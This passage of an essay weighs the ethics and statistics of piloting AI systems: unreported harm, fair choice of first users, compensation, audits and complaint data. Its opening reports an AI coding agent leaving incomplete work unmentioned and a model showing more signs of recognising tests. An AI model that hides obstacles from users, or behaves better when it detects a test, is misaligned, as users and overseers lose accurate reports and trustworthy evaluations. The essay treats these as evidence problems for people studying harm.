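Reports fall by 30%, but the number of people who unknowingly rely on incomplete work quadruples. An operator that looked only at reports would prefer the new version, even in an A/B test.

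OpenAI found the omissions through its own tests and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them. Programmers have some further protection because they can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a summary of contracts can check it only by reading the contracts.

The tests may understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If the model reports obstacles more faithfully in tests than in ordinary work, users will miss more obstacles than the test results suggest.

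Most of the user feedback on Astra that Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) was negative, with the model often misjudging what people wanted. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with". But people complain about the faults they can see, so OpenAI could satisfy these critics by making Astra much more pleasant without making it mention missing files any more often.

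Volunteers who know a tool's weaknesses may check its work, while later users may trust it because many others already do. If volunteers notice 60% of harmful errors and later users notice 20%, later users will file a third as many reports per harmed person, even if everyone who notices an error is equally willing to report it.

### Which bias matters more

In consumer releases, differences between early and later users probably distort the evidence more than reluctance to complain does. People who pay for early access to an agent can usually leave, and few have reason to fear the company. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations before releasing it to paying subscribers. Such organisations are likely to have staff who can spot and contain a fault. Harm that users don't notice may be an even larger problem in some releases, because it also affects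 tests on randomly chosen users, as it did with GPT-4o.

The evidence for this judgment is thin. RALES shows how poorly results from a selected group can apply to other people, but it concerns a drug. In the case of the Windows update, the company mishandled reports, and its volunteers may even have helped to reveal the fault, if people who move their folders to another drive are also more likely to become testers.

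In public-sector pilots, unreported harm is probably a larger source of bias than self-selection. When an agency enrols everyone in an area, as CMS did with traditional Medicare patients in six states, participants can't select themselves, so they should resemble later participants reasonably well, but the agency has difficulty finding out what happened to them. Staff can still select themselves. If the first officers to try Recidiviz's transcription tool are unusually careful, they may correct errors that busier officers would miss, and the people on their caseloads will fare better than those who come later.

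The most useful missing evidence on consumer agents is a comparison of harm among the first users and later ones, measured the same way in both groups. Juurlink and colleagues could study the wider use of spironolactone because prescriptions and hospital admissions left records whether or not patients complained. AI companies know which users had which version and when, but they seldom know what happened to them afterwards. If complaints per user about Dots fell between September and December 2026, OpenAI could not tell from that figure alone whether its agents had improved or its newer customers were missing more of the agents' mistakes.

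For public-sector pilots, the main unknown is how likely people are to report that the system wrongly refused or flagged them. To measure this as Raval did for fraud, an agency would need a list of such people, compiled without relying on appeals.

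## Whether it is fair, and who pays for the harm

An agency with such a list would know how many people its pilot had harmed. It would still have to justify exposing those people instead of others, and someone would have to bear their losses. Medical ethicists have argued about both problems for decades, and much of their reasoning applies to software.

### The case against choosing people for convenience

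In the 19th and early 20th centuries, doctors experimented mostly on poor patients in hospital wards, while private patients received most of the benefits of improved care. In *The Belmont Report* (1979), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects drew on this history and on the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from rural Black men with syphilis. The Commission asked reviewers to check whether researchers were choosing groups such as welfare patients "simply because of their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". It also said that if a study is risky and offers participants no treatment, researchers should turn first to people who carry fewer burdens, unless the study concerns a condition specific to the more burdened group.

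That exception matters for welfare pilots because Amsterdam could hardly have tested a welfare fraud model on people who never apply for welfare. But the exception doesn't cover an agency that tries a general-purpose chatbot on benefit claimants because it already has their phone numbers. The commission also declined to set policy for social experiments because it thought their problems might differ substantially from those of medicine, so its principles apply to benefit pilots only by analogy.

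*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) argues that consent alone does not make a study ethical, and includes fair selection of participants among its seven requirements. A study's scientific goals should determine who takes part, and efficiency cannot override fairness. People who bear a study's risks should be able to enjoy its benefits, and those who stand to benefit should share the risks. Researchers planning a malaria vaccine trial, for example, should ask whether participants will get the vaccine if it works.

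Twenty years later, MacKay and Saylor argued in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection* that fair selection combines four principles that can conflict. The examples in the table apply these principles to AI pilots.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it arises in AI pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Fair inclusion | Study enough kinds of people for the results to benefit everyone fairly | Trying a speech tool on speakers of several dialects |
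| Fair burden sharing | Give burdensome roles to those best able to bear them, and limit the risk | Anthropic's search for testers without sensitive accounts |
| Fair opportunity | Give people a fair chance to join when joining is likely to help them | Choosing which countries get an AI agent first |
| Fair distribution of third-party risks | Choose participants so that risks to outsiders fall fairly | Errors in officers' notes about people on parole |

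Anthropic's screening promoted fair burden sharing at the expense of fair inclusion, because it left the company with less evidence about people with sensitive accounts. When the two conflict, MacKay and Saylor lean towards inclusion because they think producing knowledge that benefits everyone fairly is perhaps the most important purpose of research. They accept some unfairness in selection if it significantly advances the researchers' purpose, no fairer method would do so without undue burden, and the purpose outweighs both the interests the unfairness frustrates and the wrong it does.

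Amsterdam's live pilot probably fails this test, because the city could have checked the model's flags without acting on them. The argument for inclusion also depends on researchers learning how the product affects the people they include. If an operator only counts complaints, a group that seldom complains bears the risk without producing the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

### Four different complaints

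Someone who calls a pilot unfair may mean that some people bear more risk than others, that nobody asked the people at risk, that the operator is exploiting them, or that other people will get the benefits. A pilot can avoid one of these faults and still have the others.

Suppose an agency pays pensions, tax refunds and benefits to 500,000 people and wants to try software that checks each payment. The software wrongly stops payments to 1 in 500 people, who lose an average of $5,000 through debts and fees. The agency could start with 5,000 benefit claimants, because it has their details and they can't refuse. It could choose 5,000 recipients at random, who also couldn't refuse. Or it could explain the risk and pay 5,000 volunteers $50 each. In each case, about ten people would be harmed.

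| Complaint | Benefit claimants | People drawn by lot | Paid volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risk | Yes, and each loss probably hurts more | Yes, but everyone had the same chance of going first | Yes, but they accepted it |
| Lack of consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exploitation | Yes | No | Depends on the pay and why they accept it |
| Benefits go to others | Yes, if the software mainly saves taxpayers money | Less so, since they resemble later users | Partly, though they keep the $50 |

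A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of going first, but it will pick some claimants who can't afford to miss a payment. Fair burden sharing would excuse them. *Fair subject selection in clinical research* (MacKay, 2016) rejects the rule that researchers should exclude people who are more susceptible to risk, and argues for formal equality of opportunity instead. That position suits a trial that people want to join better than a compulsory pilot that most would rather avoid.

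A lottery does not address consent, and people may resent it even when it is fair. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that chose at random who would receive money. Some people who were left out thought this was unfair.

Exploitation is harder to define. The philosophers Zwolinski and Wertheimer, quoted in *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People*, describe it as taking unfair advantage of someone. The unfairness may lie in the outcome or in the process, as with coercion or fraud. The agency exploits the claimants because it gets a cheap test by relying on their inability to refuse. It doesn't exploit the people it chooses by lottery, since it would have picked them whether they were weak or strong, but it still imposes a risk on them without asking.

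Volunteers can consent and still be exploited, if need leads them to accept too little. According to *Uterus Transplants and the Potential for Harm*, Wertheimer separates harmful exploitation from the kind that leaves both sides better off, and thinks that only the harmful kind makes a case for intervening. In the example, each volunteer's expected loss is $10 (1/500 of $5,000), so a $50 payment leaves the average volunteer ahead. The agency pays $250,000 in total, and the harm comes to $50,000. Yet each of the ten people harmed is $4,950 worse off, because the agency pays volunteers only for taking the risk and doesn't compensate them for injuries.

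Paying volunteers may also draw in the same people the agency was trying to spare. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* describes a common worry that payment attracts poorer people, who then bear the burdens of research while better-off people get most of the benefits. Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019), in *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, interviewed US drug-trial volunteers, most of whom had low incomes. Of those volunteers, 68% belonged to minority groups, and only a quarter worked full-time or ran a business.

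These volunteers turned down some trials. One man who had joined about 70 studies refused any that involved his nervous system, whatever the pay. But a person can choose carefully among risky jobs and still take them because there is no better work. Wertheimer would call the lack of better work an injustice in the volunteers' background and reserve the word exploitation for an unfair deal with the clinic. *'Relief of oppression'* sets out this distinction.

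The pattern is not universal. Rein-Hedin, Schultzberg and colleagues (*Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials*, 2025) surveyed 135 volunteers in Sweden. The volunteers had low incomes, but over a third were students, and neither migrants nor unemployed people were overrepresented. Only 13% had joined five or more trials, compared with 51% of the Americans. Pay might also spread the burden if it is high enough to attract people who don't need the money. MacKay and Walker (*Paying for Fairness?*, 2021) discuss a proposal by Lynch and colleagues to use payment partly for that purpose.

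Using unpaid testers raises less concern when they share the operator's goals. *Ethical considerations for HIV cure-related research at the end of life* makes this argument about dying patients who join studies that cannot help them. The argument applies more easily to Windows enthusiasts who test updates because they want a better Windows.

A pilot that recruits well-paid, well-informed volunteers from every income group would probably address the four complaints best. But volunteers can differ from later users in ways that affect the risk, so the fairest pilot may not give the most reliable forecast.

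### Someone has to go first

The strongest defence of pilots is that every system has first users, and without a pilot everyone is a first user. If the agency launched its software for all 500,000 people at once, about 1,000 would lose their money instead of ten. The claimants in the pilot would face the same 1 in 500 risk in a full launch, so the pilot leaves them no worse off. Anyone who prefers a full launch because it treats people equally must accept that about 990 more people would lose their money.

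Some people seem to judge tests more harshly than untested policies. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director had printed the steps on every doctor's badge, some that the director had put them on posters, and some that the director was randomly assigning patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

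The researchers found the same effect, usually smaller, in most other topics they tested. The table shows the share of participants who called each decision inappropriate in four of those topics.

| Subject | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
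| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Participants also held experiments to a stricter standard of consent than policies. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people in it. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had asked those people either.

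Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut one, but 60% will object to an experiment that serves one or the other at random, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The table fits this account, since in every row the objections to the two policies add up to at least about as much as the objections to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues also estimated how people would have rated the policy they liked less, and found that the experiments were rated no worse than that.

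A different criticism of the hospital study is that only people who read about the experiment learned that the director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient, which they could reasonably object to.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, and across all five, 24% objected to the experiment alone. This answers the dessert argument, at least for those scenarios. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

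Later work has made the finding look less general. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original effect in 2023 but did not find it consistently in six altered versions, and concluded that it was not robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that the altered versions changed too many details at once to tell which ones mattered.

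People may also be more willing to run experiments than their moral judgments suggest. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a scheme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought testing two ways of promoting it was the most moral option. But when a separate group made a choice that could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy experts.

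The stakes were low, since the households would get either a letter or a reminder inside the refrigerator. The voters were not in the experiment themselves, and they could earn money later by predicting its results. Their votes show that people will accept an experiment on others for what they might learn from it, which is the arrangement that worried the Belmont commission.

These studies apply only partly to AI pilots. They mostly compare two acceptable policies, while a pilot exposes people to a new system that may be worse than the old one. A claimant who asks why the agency chose claimants is objecting to the selection, and may not object to testing. But the research suggests that officials could face more criticism for a careful pilot than for a reckless launch. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* similarly reports that when programmes had uncertain effects, Norwegian agencies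 found it easier to introduce them on a large scale than to phase them in, partly because politicians want to be seen to act.

### When going first is a benefit

People sometimes fight for early access. In the 1980s, AIDS was fatal and had no effective treatment, and many patients saw a drug trial as their only chance of care. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. For the placebo group, waiting for the drug was more dangerous than taking it. Activists demanded wider access to experimental drugs, and in October 1988 they surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government later created a "parallel track" that let some patients take unapproved drugs outside trials.

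MacKay and Saylor's principles allow for this. The question is who gets the opportunity when a study is likely to help its participants, and who should bear the burden when it is likely to burden them. The same study can help one person and burden another. An AI agent that handles paperwork might greatly help someone who can't use a keyboard but be a needless risk to someone who can.

People can also be wrong about which kind of study they are in. After AZT helped very sick patients, many doctors gave it to people with HIV who had no symptoms. In 1993, a large European trial called Concorde found that starting the drug this early did not help them live longer over about three years. Patients who had won early access had accepted its side effects for little lasting gain.

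The argument from AIDS is therefore strongest for people who ask for the new product and are in serious danger without it. It does little to justify a fraud-detection pilot, since few claimants would ask to be among the first people the software investigates.

### How many people a pilot protects

The claim that a pilot harms fewer people assumes that the operator will stop if the pilot goes badly. In the agency's case, a full launch harms 1,000 people. A pilot of 5,000 harms about ten and, if the agency then expands, another 990 among the remaining 495,000. The average number of people harmed is therefore:

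**10 + (chance that the launch goes ahead × 990)**

Suppose the agency expands only if nobody reports harm. If each harmed person has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of no reports is about 37%, as in the earlier 5,000-person example. The average number harmed is then 10 + (0.368 × 990), or about 374. If the chance of reporting is 50%, the average falls to about 17.

| Reporting probability | Expected reports | Average harmed if one report stops the launch | Average harmed if it takes five reports |
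|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 906 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 374 | 996 |
| 50% | 5 | 17 | 446 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 39 |

The average of 374 combines two very different outcomes. About 63% of the time, the agency receives a report and stops after harming around ten people. The rest of the time, it harms about 1,000. If the agency waits for five reports before stopping, and only a tenth of the people harmed report it, the pilot protects almost nobody.

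Few operators could stop a pilot after a single report, even though that rule looks much better in the table. If 1 in 5,000 unharmed people mistakenly blames the software for something, the agency should expect one mistaken report from the pilot. The rule would then stop a harmless system 63% of the time.

Stopping or delaying a useful system also harms the people it would have helped. Suppose the software would save 1 in 200 people a year from a loss as large as the one it causes. During a six-month pilot, about 1,240 people still waiting for the software would suffer a loss it would have prevented, which is more than the 990 injuries the pilot could prevent. For a system with large and fairly certain benefits, a long pilot can do more harm than a quick launch.

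A pilot that works well makes the risk more unequal. People in the first group face a risk of 1 in 500 however many of those harmed report it. If half of them do and one report stops the launch, the risk to each later user is about 1 in 74,000, because the launch rarely goes ahead. The first group's risk is about 150 times as high. If only 10% report it, the first group's risk is less than three times as high, but only because later users face a much greater risk.

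The defence of the pilot therefore depends on the operator finding out about the harm. If the operator does, ten people suffer so that hundreds of others don't, and those ten have a strong claim on everyone who was spared. With 50% reporting, the pilot prevents about 983 injuries, which avoids $4.9 million in harm at $5,000 per injury. Compensating the ten in full would cost $50,000, or about 1% of that amount.

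### Compensation for research injuries

US law does not generally require such compensation even in medical research. Under the Common Rule, researchers whose study involves more than minimal risk must tell participants whether they will get any treatment or compensation for an injury, but the researchers do not have to provide either. An injured participant may then have to rely on health insurance or sue, which usually means proving negligence, and a drug can injure someone even when no one was negligent. In 2011 a presidential bioethics commission concluded that participants should not have to pay for treatment of research injuries, but it recommended further study of a national compensation system, and Congress has not created one.

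International ethics codes were also slow to address the problem. When Emanuel, Wendler and Grady compared the main guidelines in 2000, they found that only those from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences had a section on compensation for injuries.

European law is more generous, requiring EU countries to have arrangements such as insurance to compensate people injured in drug trials. In Germany, the sponsor must generally buy insurance that pays even when nobody is at fault, with cover of at least €500,000 for a participant who dies or becomes permanently unable to work. This puts the cost of an injury on the organisation that chose to run the trial, and gives the insurer a reason to ask how dangerous the trial is.

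An agency could arrange something similar for software. In the example, insuring every participant would cost about $10 a head plus the insurer's expenses, much less than the $50 paid to each volunteer, and the payouts would go to the people who were harmed. A promise to pay also gives people a reason to report harm, although it would attract some false claims.

A company that tests a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions is liable for damage under existing EU and national law, but the EU AI Act doesn't require it to buy insurance or to pay for harm when there was no fault or defect.

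### Liability in consumer terms

Consumer AI companies use their contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's US terms in 2025 capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments.

Under OpenAI's formula, a free user could recover at most $100, a subscriber paying $20 a month $240, and one paying $200 a month $2,400. The cap depends on the subscription price rather than on what the agent can access, so an agent with access to a $20 subscriber's email and bank card could easily cost them more than they could recover.

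Early users may get even less protection than later ones. OpenAI's service terms offered beta features "as-is" and excluded them from any promise to cover customers' legal claims. The company's caution is understandable, since it knows least about the faults of a new product, but it leaves users with the weakest guarantee when they face the most uncertainty. The Common Rule, by contrast, bars researchers from asking participants to waive their legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence.

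Courts don't always enforce such limits. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to avoid liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data without proof of negligence, and bars them from limiting that liability by contract. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose AI agent bought the wrong flights.

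Bystanders haven't agreed to any terms, so the liability caps don't bind them. A stranger whom an agent defames or defrauds may be legally entitled to claim more than the agent's own user can, but has to discover that an AI agent was involved, work out whether its user or its developer was responsible, and usually prove that one of them was careless.

### Redress for people wrongly denied benefits

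People who are wrongly refused a public benefit can usually get the missing payments if they win an appeal, but they are seldom compensated for the harm caused by going without them. In the US food stamp program, states generally restore no more than 12 months of lost benefits. A family that wrongly loses $400 a month and discovers the mistake after 18 months would get back $4,800 of the $7,200 it should have received. If it borrowed money for food, it would also have to pay the interest itself.

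Back payments do not help a patient who went without needed treatment. In the Medicare trial of AI review, nobody compensates patients for the months they spend in pain without an injection.

Large groups can do better by suing together, as Australians did over Robodebt. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over its MiDAS system. Divided equally among the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, that would have been $500 each, seven years or more after the accusations. A lawyer is unlikely to take a case for ten people harmed by a pilot if each would recover only $500.

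All these forms of redress require the injured person to recognise the harm and make a claim. If only one of the ten people in the agency's pilot does so, the agency pays $5,000 for $50,000 of harm, and the other nine bear their own losses. Unreported harm makes the pilot cheaper as well as making the software look safer, so an agency that worries mainly about its budget has little reason to look for the other nine.

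## Collecting evidence from people who do not complain

An agency can find harm that would otherwise go unreported by asking every participant what happened, checking a sample of cases itself, or making it easier and safer to complain. It can also choose a first group that includes people likely to speak up. Regulators can require some operators to report harm whether or not a victim complains.

### Asking people on a schedule

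In active follow-up, staff contact participants at set times, and how much they learn depends on how they ask. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies, most of which compared an open question, such as "how have you been feeling?", with a checklist of symptoms. Participants nearly always reported more with a checklist. In studies that gave the two kinds of question to different people, the share reporting at least one symptom was 12% to 64% as high with the open question as with the checklist. For example, if 50% of people given a checklist reported a symptom, 6% to 32% of people asked an open question would report one.

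Open questions tend to bring out the symptoms that bother people most. Six of the ten studies that used both an open question and a checklist with the same people, and compared the kinds of symptoms reported, found this. But people can leave out serious symptoms with either method. In one study, 31 people who rated a side effect as severe on a checklist had not mentioned it when asked an open question. In another, 36% of the patients who told an interviewer that a drug had caused them sexual problems had left this off an earlier checklist, even though some were concerned enough to secretly cut their dose.

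A checklist reminds people of things they had forgotten or thought too trivial to mention, but *How experiences become data*, a study of malaria and HIV drug trials, concludes that checklists alone are unlikely to overcome fears of reporting. Benefit claimants may answer cautiously when the caller is from the office that pays them, so an agency would probably learn more by hiring an outside organisation to make the calls and withhold the names of those who complain.

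Participants may also assume that staff already know what went wrong. Allen and colleagues describe outpatients at a Tanzanian trial site who sometimes let the clinicians decide what was worth reporting. A claimant could easily assume that a caseworker can see an underpayment on the screen.

Asking participants about harm could reveal many more cases in the earlier pilot of 5,000 people, ten of whom suffer serious harm. Suppose 60% of participants answer a follow-up call, and 80% of the harmed people who answer describe the harm. The agency would expect to hear of about five cases instead of one, and the chance of hearing of none would fall from 37% to under 1%. Both rates are invented, and the agency would hear of fewer cases if the people who had lost the most were the hardest to reach, for example because they had lost their homes or phones.

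Detailed questions also pick up many problems that the system did not cause. Three of the drug studies found a significant difference between treatment groups only with a checklist, but one found it only with an open question. An agency should therefore ask similar people outside the pilot the same questions. If 4% of claimants in the pilot report a missing payment and 3% of the others do, the system probably accounts for about one percentage point of the 4%.

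Readers of trial results often cannot tell how hard the researchers looked for harm. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* examined 184 reports in four leading medical journals and found that only 29% gave details of the prompts staff used to ask about adverse events. An operator that announces "no serious problems" after a pilot should also publish the questions it asked and the response rate.

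### Auditing outcomes

An operator can pick cases at random and check what happened in each, instead of asking people. From 2009 to 2012, a university hospital in Linköping, Sweden, checked 20 patient records a month. Nurses spent up to 20 minutes looking for signs of harm in each record, then decided with a doctor whether medical care had caused any.

*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that the reviewers found 271 harms, eight of them fatal, in 960 records. Only 17 of the 271 (6.3%) were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system, even though it received about 7,000 reports a year. A large number of reports therefore doesn't show that most harms are being reported. Other hospitals have had similar results. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites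 a 2016 review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% of the harms that this kind of record search found.

An audit like this provides the reporting probability used in the corrected rule of three. For the hospital, it is 17 out of 271, or about 6%, although this mostly reflects the habits of staff, who file most of the reports. An agency could estimate its own reporting probability by checking how many of the people its auditors found to be harmed had already complained.

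The main limit is sample size. The table shows what auditors should expect from a pilot of 5,000 if they recognise every harm they see.

| Cases audited | Harms found if the rate is 1 in 50 | Harms found if the rate is 1 in 500 | Chance of finding none at 1 in 500 | Highest rate consistent with finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 1.2 | 30% | 1 in 200 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 3 | 5% | 1 in 500 |
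| 5,000 | 100 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 1 in 1,667 |

An audit of 600 cases would reveal a harm that affects 1 in 50 but could easily miss one that affects 1 in 500. Even so, if only a tenth of those harmed would complain, an audit that finds no harm is slightly stronger evidence than silence from all 5,000 participants, which rules out only rates above 1 in 167. The audit also doesn't require anyone to guess how likely harmed people are to complain.

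Auditors can find many more harms if they know which decisions are likely to cause them. Suppose the system refuses 1,000 of the 5,000 claims, and all ten harms are wrongful refusals. A random audit of 600 claims would find about one of them, but an audit of 600 refusals would find about six. The agency should still check some approved claims at random, in case the harm is of a kind nobody expected.

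Auditors also need a broad definition of harm. In 2025 the US health department's inspector general traced 299 harms among 770 Medicare patients and found that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The inspector general's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not consider the events harmful because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. Similarly, if an agency doesn't count a payment three weeks late as harm, it could audit every case and report no harm.

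Some harm is never recorded. A Massachusetts study, *Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review* (Weissman, Schneider and Weingart, 2008), checked patients' accounts against their hospital records. Nearly 23% of patients described a complication during or soon after their stay, while reviewers found one in the records of only about 11%, according to *Surveying Patients Can Help Reduce Occurrences Of Adverse Events In Hospitals*. Patients may have included some minor problems or misjudged the cause, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An audit of WISeR's decisions would also miss patients whose doctors never submitted a request. To find them, auditors would have to start from a list of patients with the relevant diagnosis.

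Physical inspection avoids the problem of incomplete files. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2020) compared residents' complaints in Kansas City with inspectors' scores for 29,884 stretches of street. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad streets, although their streets were in worse condition. These residents gave priority to more serious problems, so not reporting potholes didn't mean they would report nothing.

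### Counting duplicate reports

Inspecting every street is expensive. The method that Liu and colleagues devised for fallen trees needs only residents' reports, because it judges how readily people report a fault by how often others report it again. Adding up all the faults of one kind in one neighbourhood gives:

**reporting rate = number of later reports ÷ total days observed after the first report**

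The average wait before somebody first reports a fault is 1 divided by this rate. The count for each fault starts just after the first report and excludes it. It ends when the city inspects or repairs the fault, or after a fixed maximum, such as 100 days. The researcher must not choose the end to avoid later reports. For example, if the count always stopped just before the second report, the calculated rate would always be zero.

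Suppose a city receives first reports of 20 fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods and observes each set of trees for a total of 100 days. People send 30 more reports about the trees in the first neighbourhood and 10 more about those in the second.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Trees reported | 20 | 20 |
| Later reports | 30 | 10 |
| Reporting rate per tree | 0.3 a day | 0.1 a day |
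| Average wait for a first report | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| Chance that nobody reports a tree within ten days | 5% | 37% |
| Estimated number of fallen trees | 21 | 32 |

The last two rows assume that residents clear any unreported tree after ten days, and that people report independently and at a steady rate. The chance of no report in ten days is then e^(−10 × rate). The two neighbourhoods had the same number of reported trees, but the second probably had about 50% more when unreported ones are included.

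Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. After allowing for the type and seriousness of the problem, they found that people in downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of people in parts of Queens. Manhattan's overall rate was about twice that of Queens. The estimated time before a typical hazardous tree was first reported was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a problem with roots or pavements, it was 111 days and 221 days. The researchers also checked their estimates against data from storms, since the city knows roughly when trees fell during them.

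The method suits faults that many strangers run into separately. Liu and colleagues suggest also using it for software bugs, and it might work for a government chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer about a deadline. The operator would have to recognise which reports describe the same fault, which Microsoft's Feedback Hub often failed to do before the Windows update that deleted files. The method would also fail if complaints spread on social media, because people who copy each other's complaints are not reporting independently.

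An agency would receive almost no duplicate complaints about private harms, such as a wrongly refused claim, whether 5% or 95% of the people affected complained.

Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, studied a less public problem, broken heating in New York apartment buildings. Their model uses a building's structure and boiler to predict whether the heating fails, and the neighbourhood's social characteristics to predict whether a household will complain. If each household has an independent 5% chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint from a building with n households is 1 − 0.95^n. This chance is 64% with 20 households, 14% with three, and 5% with one.

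An agency could build a similar model for benefits, predicting errors from features of the claim and complaints from features of the claimant. It would have to keep the two sets of features separate, but in welfare they overlap. Irregular work, for example, could make a payment error more likely and also leave someone less time to complain.

### Making complaints easier and safer

In October 2020 the FTC redesigned the website where people report fraud. The old site had seven steps, let users tell their story only at the sixth, and warned them early that the agency could not resolve individual complaints. The new site had two steps, let users tell their story in the first, and told them that a report would help protect their community.

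Grosz and Raval (2024) found in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* that completed online complaints rose by 28%. Traffic to the site did not rise, and neither did complaints by phone or to other bodies, so the extra complaints came from people who would previously have given up partway through. More people also gave their age, postcode and the name of the company.

The new form did not close the racial gaps that Raval had found earlier. Complaints rose by 31% among white consumers, 27% among Black consumers and 24% among Latino consumers, with each person's group inferred from their name. Complaints did shift towards areas whose residents had been less likely to complain, by Raval's earlier weights. But a simpler form helps only people who have already decided to visit the site, and Grosz and Raval cite a survey in which just 5% of fraud victims had complained to a government agency or a Better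 Business Bureau.

A 28% rise in reporting would help a small pilot only a little. If the probability of reporting rose from 10% to 12.8%, the agency in the 5,000-person example would still have a 28% chance of receiving no reports. An operator should avoid changing its reporting form between stages, since the new form could make an unchanged system look 28% more harmful.

Removing the penalty for reporting may matter more when people have something to lose. A clinic could promise full payment to any trial volunteer whom it sends home for medical reasons, so that reporting dizziness on the third day would not reduce their pay. The interviews with volunteers suggest this would help, because fear of dismissal influenced what they reported, but the interviews don't measure how much. The promise would also tempt some people to invent a symptom and leave early with the full fee. Paying for the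 remaining days only if they return for check-ups would reduce that temptation.

An agency can send parolees' complaints about false notes to someone other than the supervising officer. It can also keep paying a claimant while it investigates a complaint. Both changes make complaining less risky without requiring people to trust the official who may have made the mistake.

Advocates can report problems for people who won't do so themselves. In March 2021 the FTC gave legal aid providers their own links for reporting fraud against their clients. Grosz and Raval found no significant overall rise in online complaints after the agency's press release, although complaints from mobile phones rose by 7%. They measured the effect of the press release, so the links may have done more over time. A legal aid lawyer who sees six similar refusals in a month can also recognise a pattern that no single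 client could see, as the doctors in the Medicare trial did.

### Choosing the first group at random

An operator that chooses its first group at random will usually include some people who complain readily. Suppose a pilot harms ten people. If all ten are claimants who each have a 5% chance of reporting the harm, the chance that the agency receives no reports is about 60%. If two of the ten are instead people who each have a 50% chance of reporting it, that chance falls to about 17%.

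This works only if the fault affects both kinds of people. Confident pensioners won't reveal an error that occurs only when someone has two part-time jobs. An agency might also fix the problems that its most vocal participants raise and take the quiet that follows as a sign that everyone is safe.

Random choice also makes the people still waiting a fair comparison group. The agency can compare rent arrears or hospital admissions in the two groups without relying on complaints. If CMS had chosen clinics by lot within each state, researchers could have compared patients in the same state instead of comparing six states with the rest of the country.

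Comparing people in the pilot with people still waiting to join is much better at finding common harms than rare ones. Suppose each group has 5,000 people, and 2% of each would fall behind on rent anyway. A system that pushes another 1 in 50 into arrears would produce about 200 cases in the pilot group against 100 in the waiting group, an unmistakable difference. If it pushes another 1 in 500 into arrears, the count would be about 110 against 100, and chance alone often causes a gap that large.

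### Safety boards and stopping rules

Somebody still has to act on the evidence. Large drug trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors, statisticians and others who are independent of the researchers. The board examines the results at planned points during the trial. It can see which patients received the drug, which the researchers usually can't. It then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

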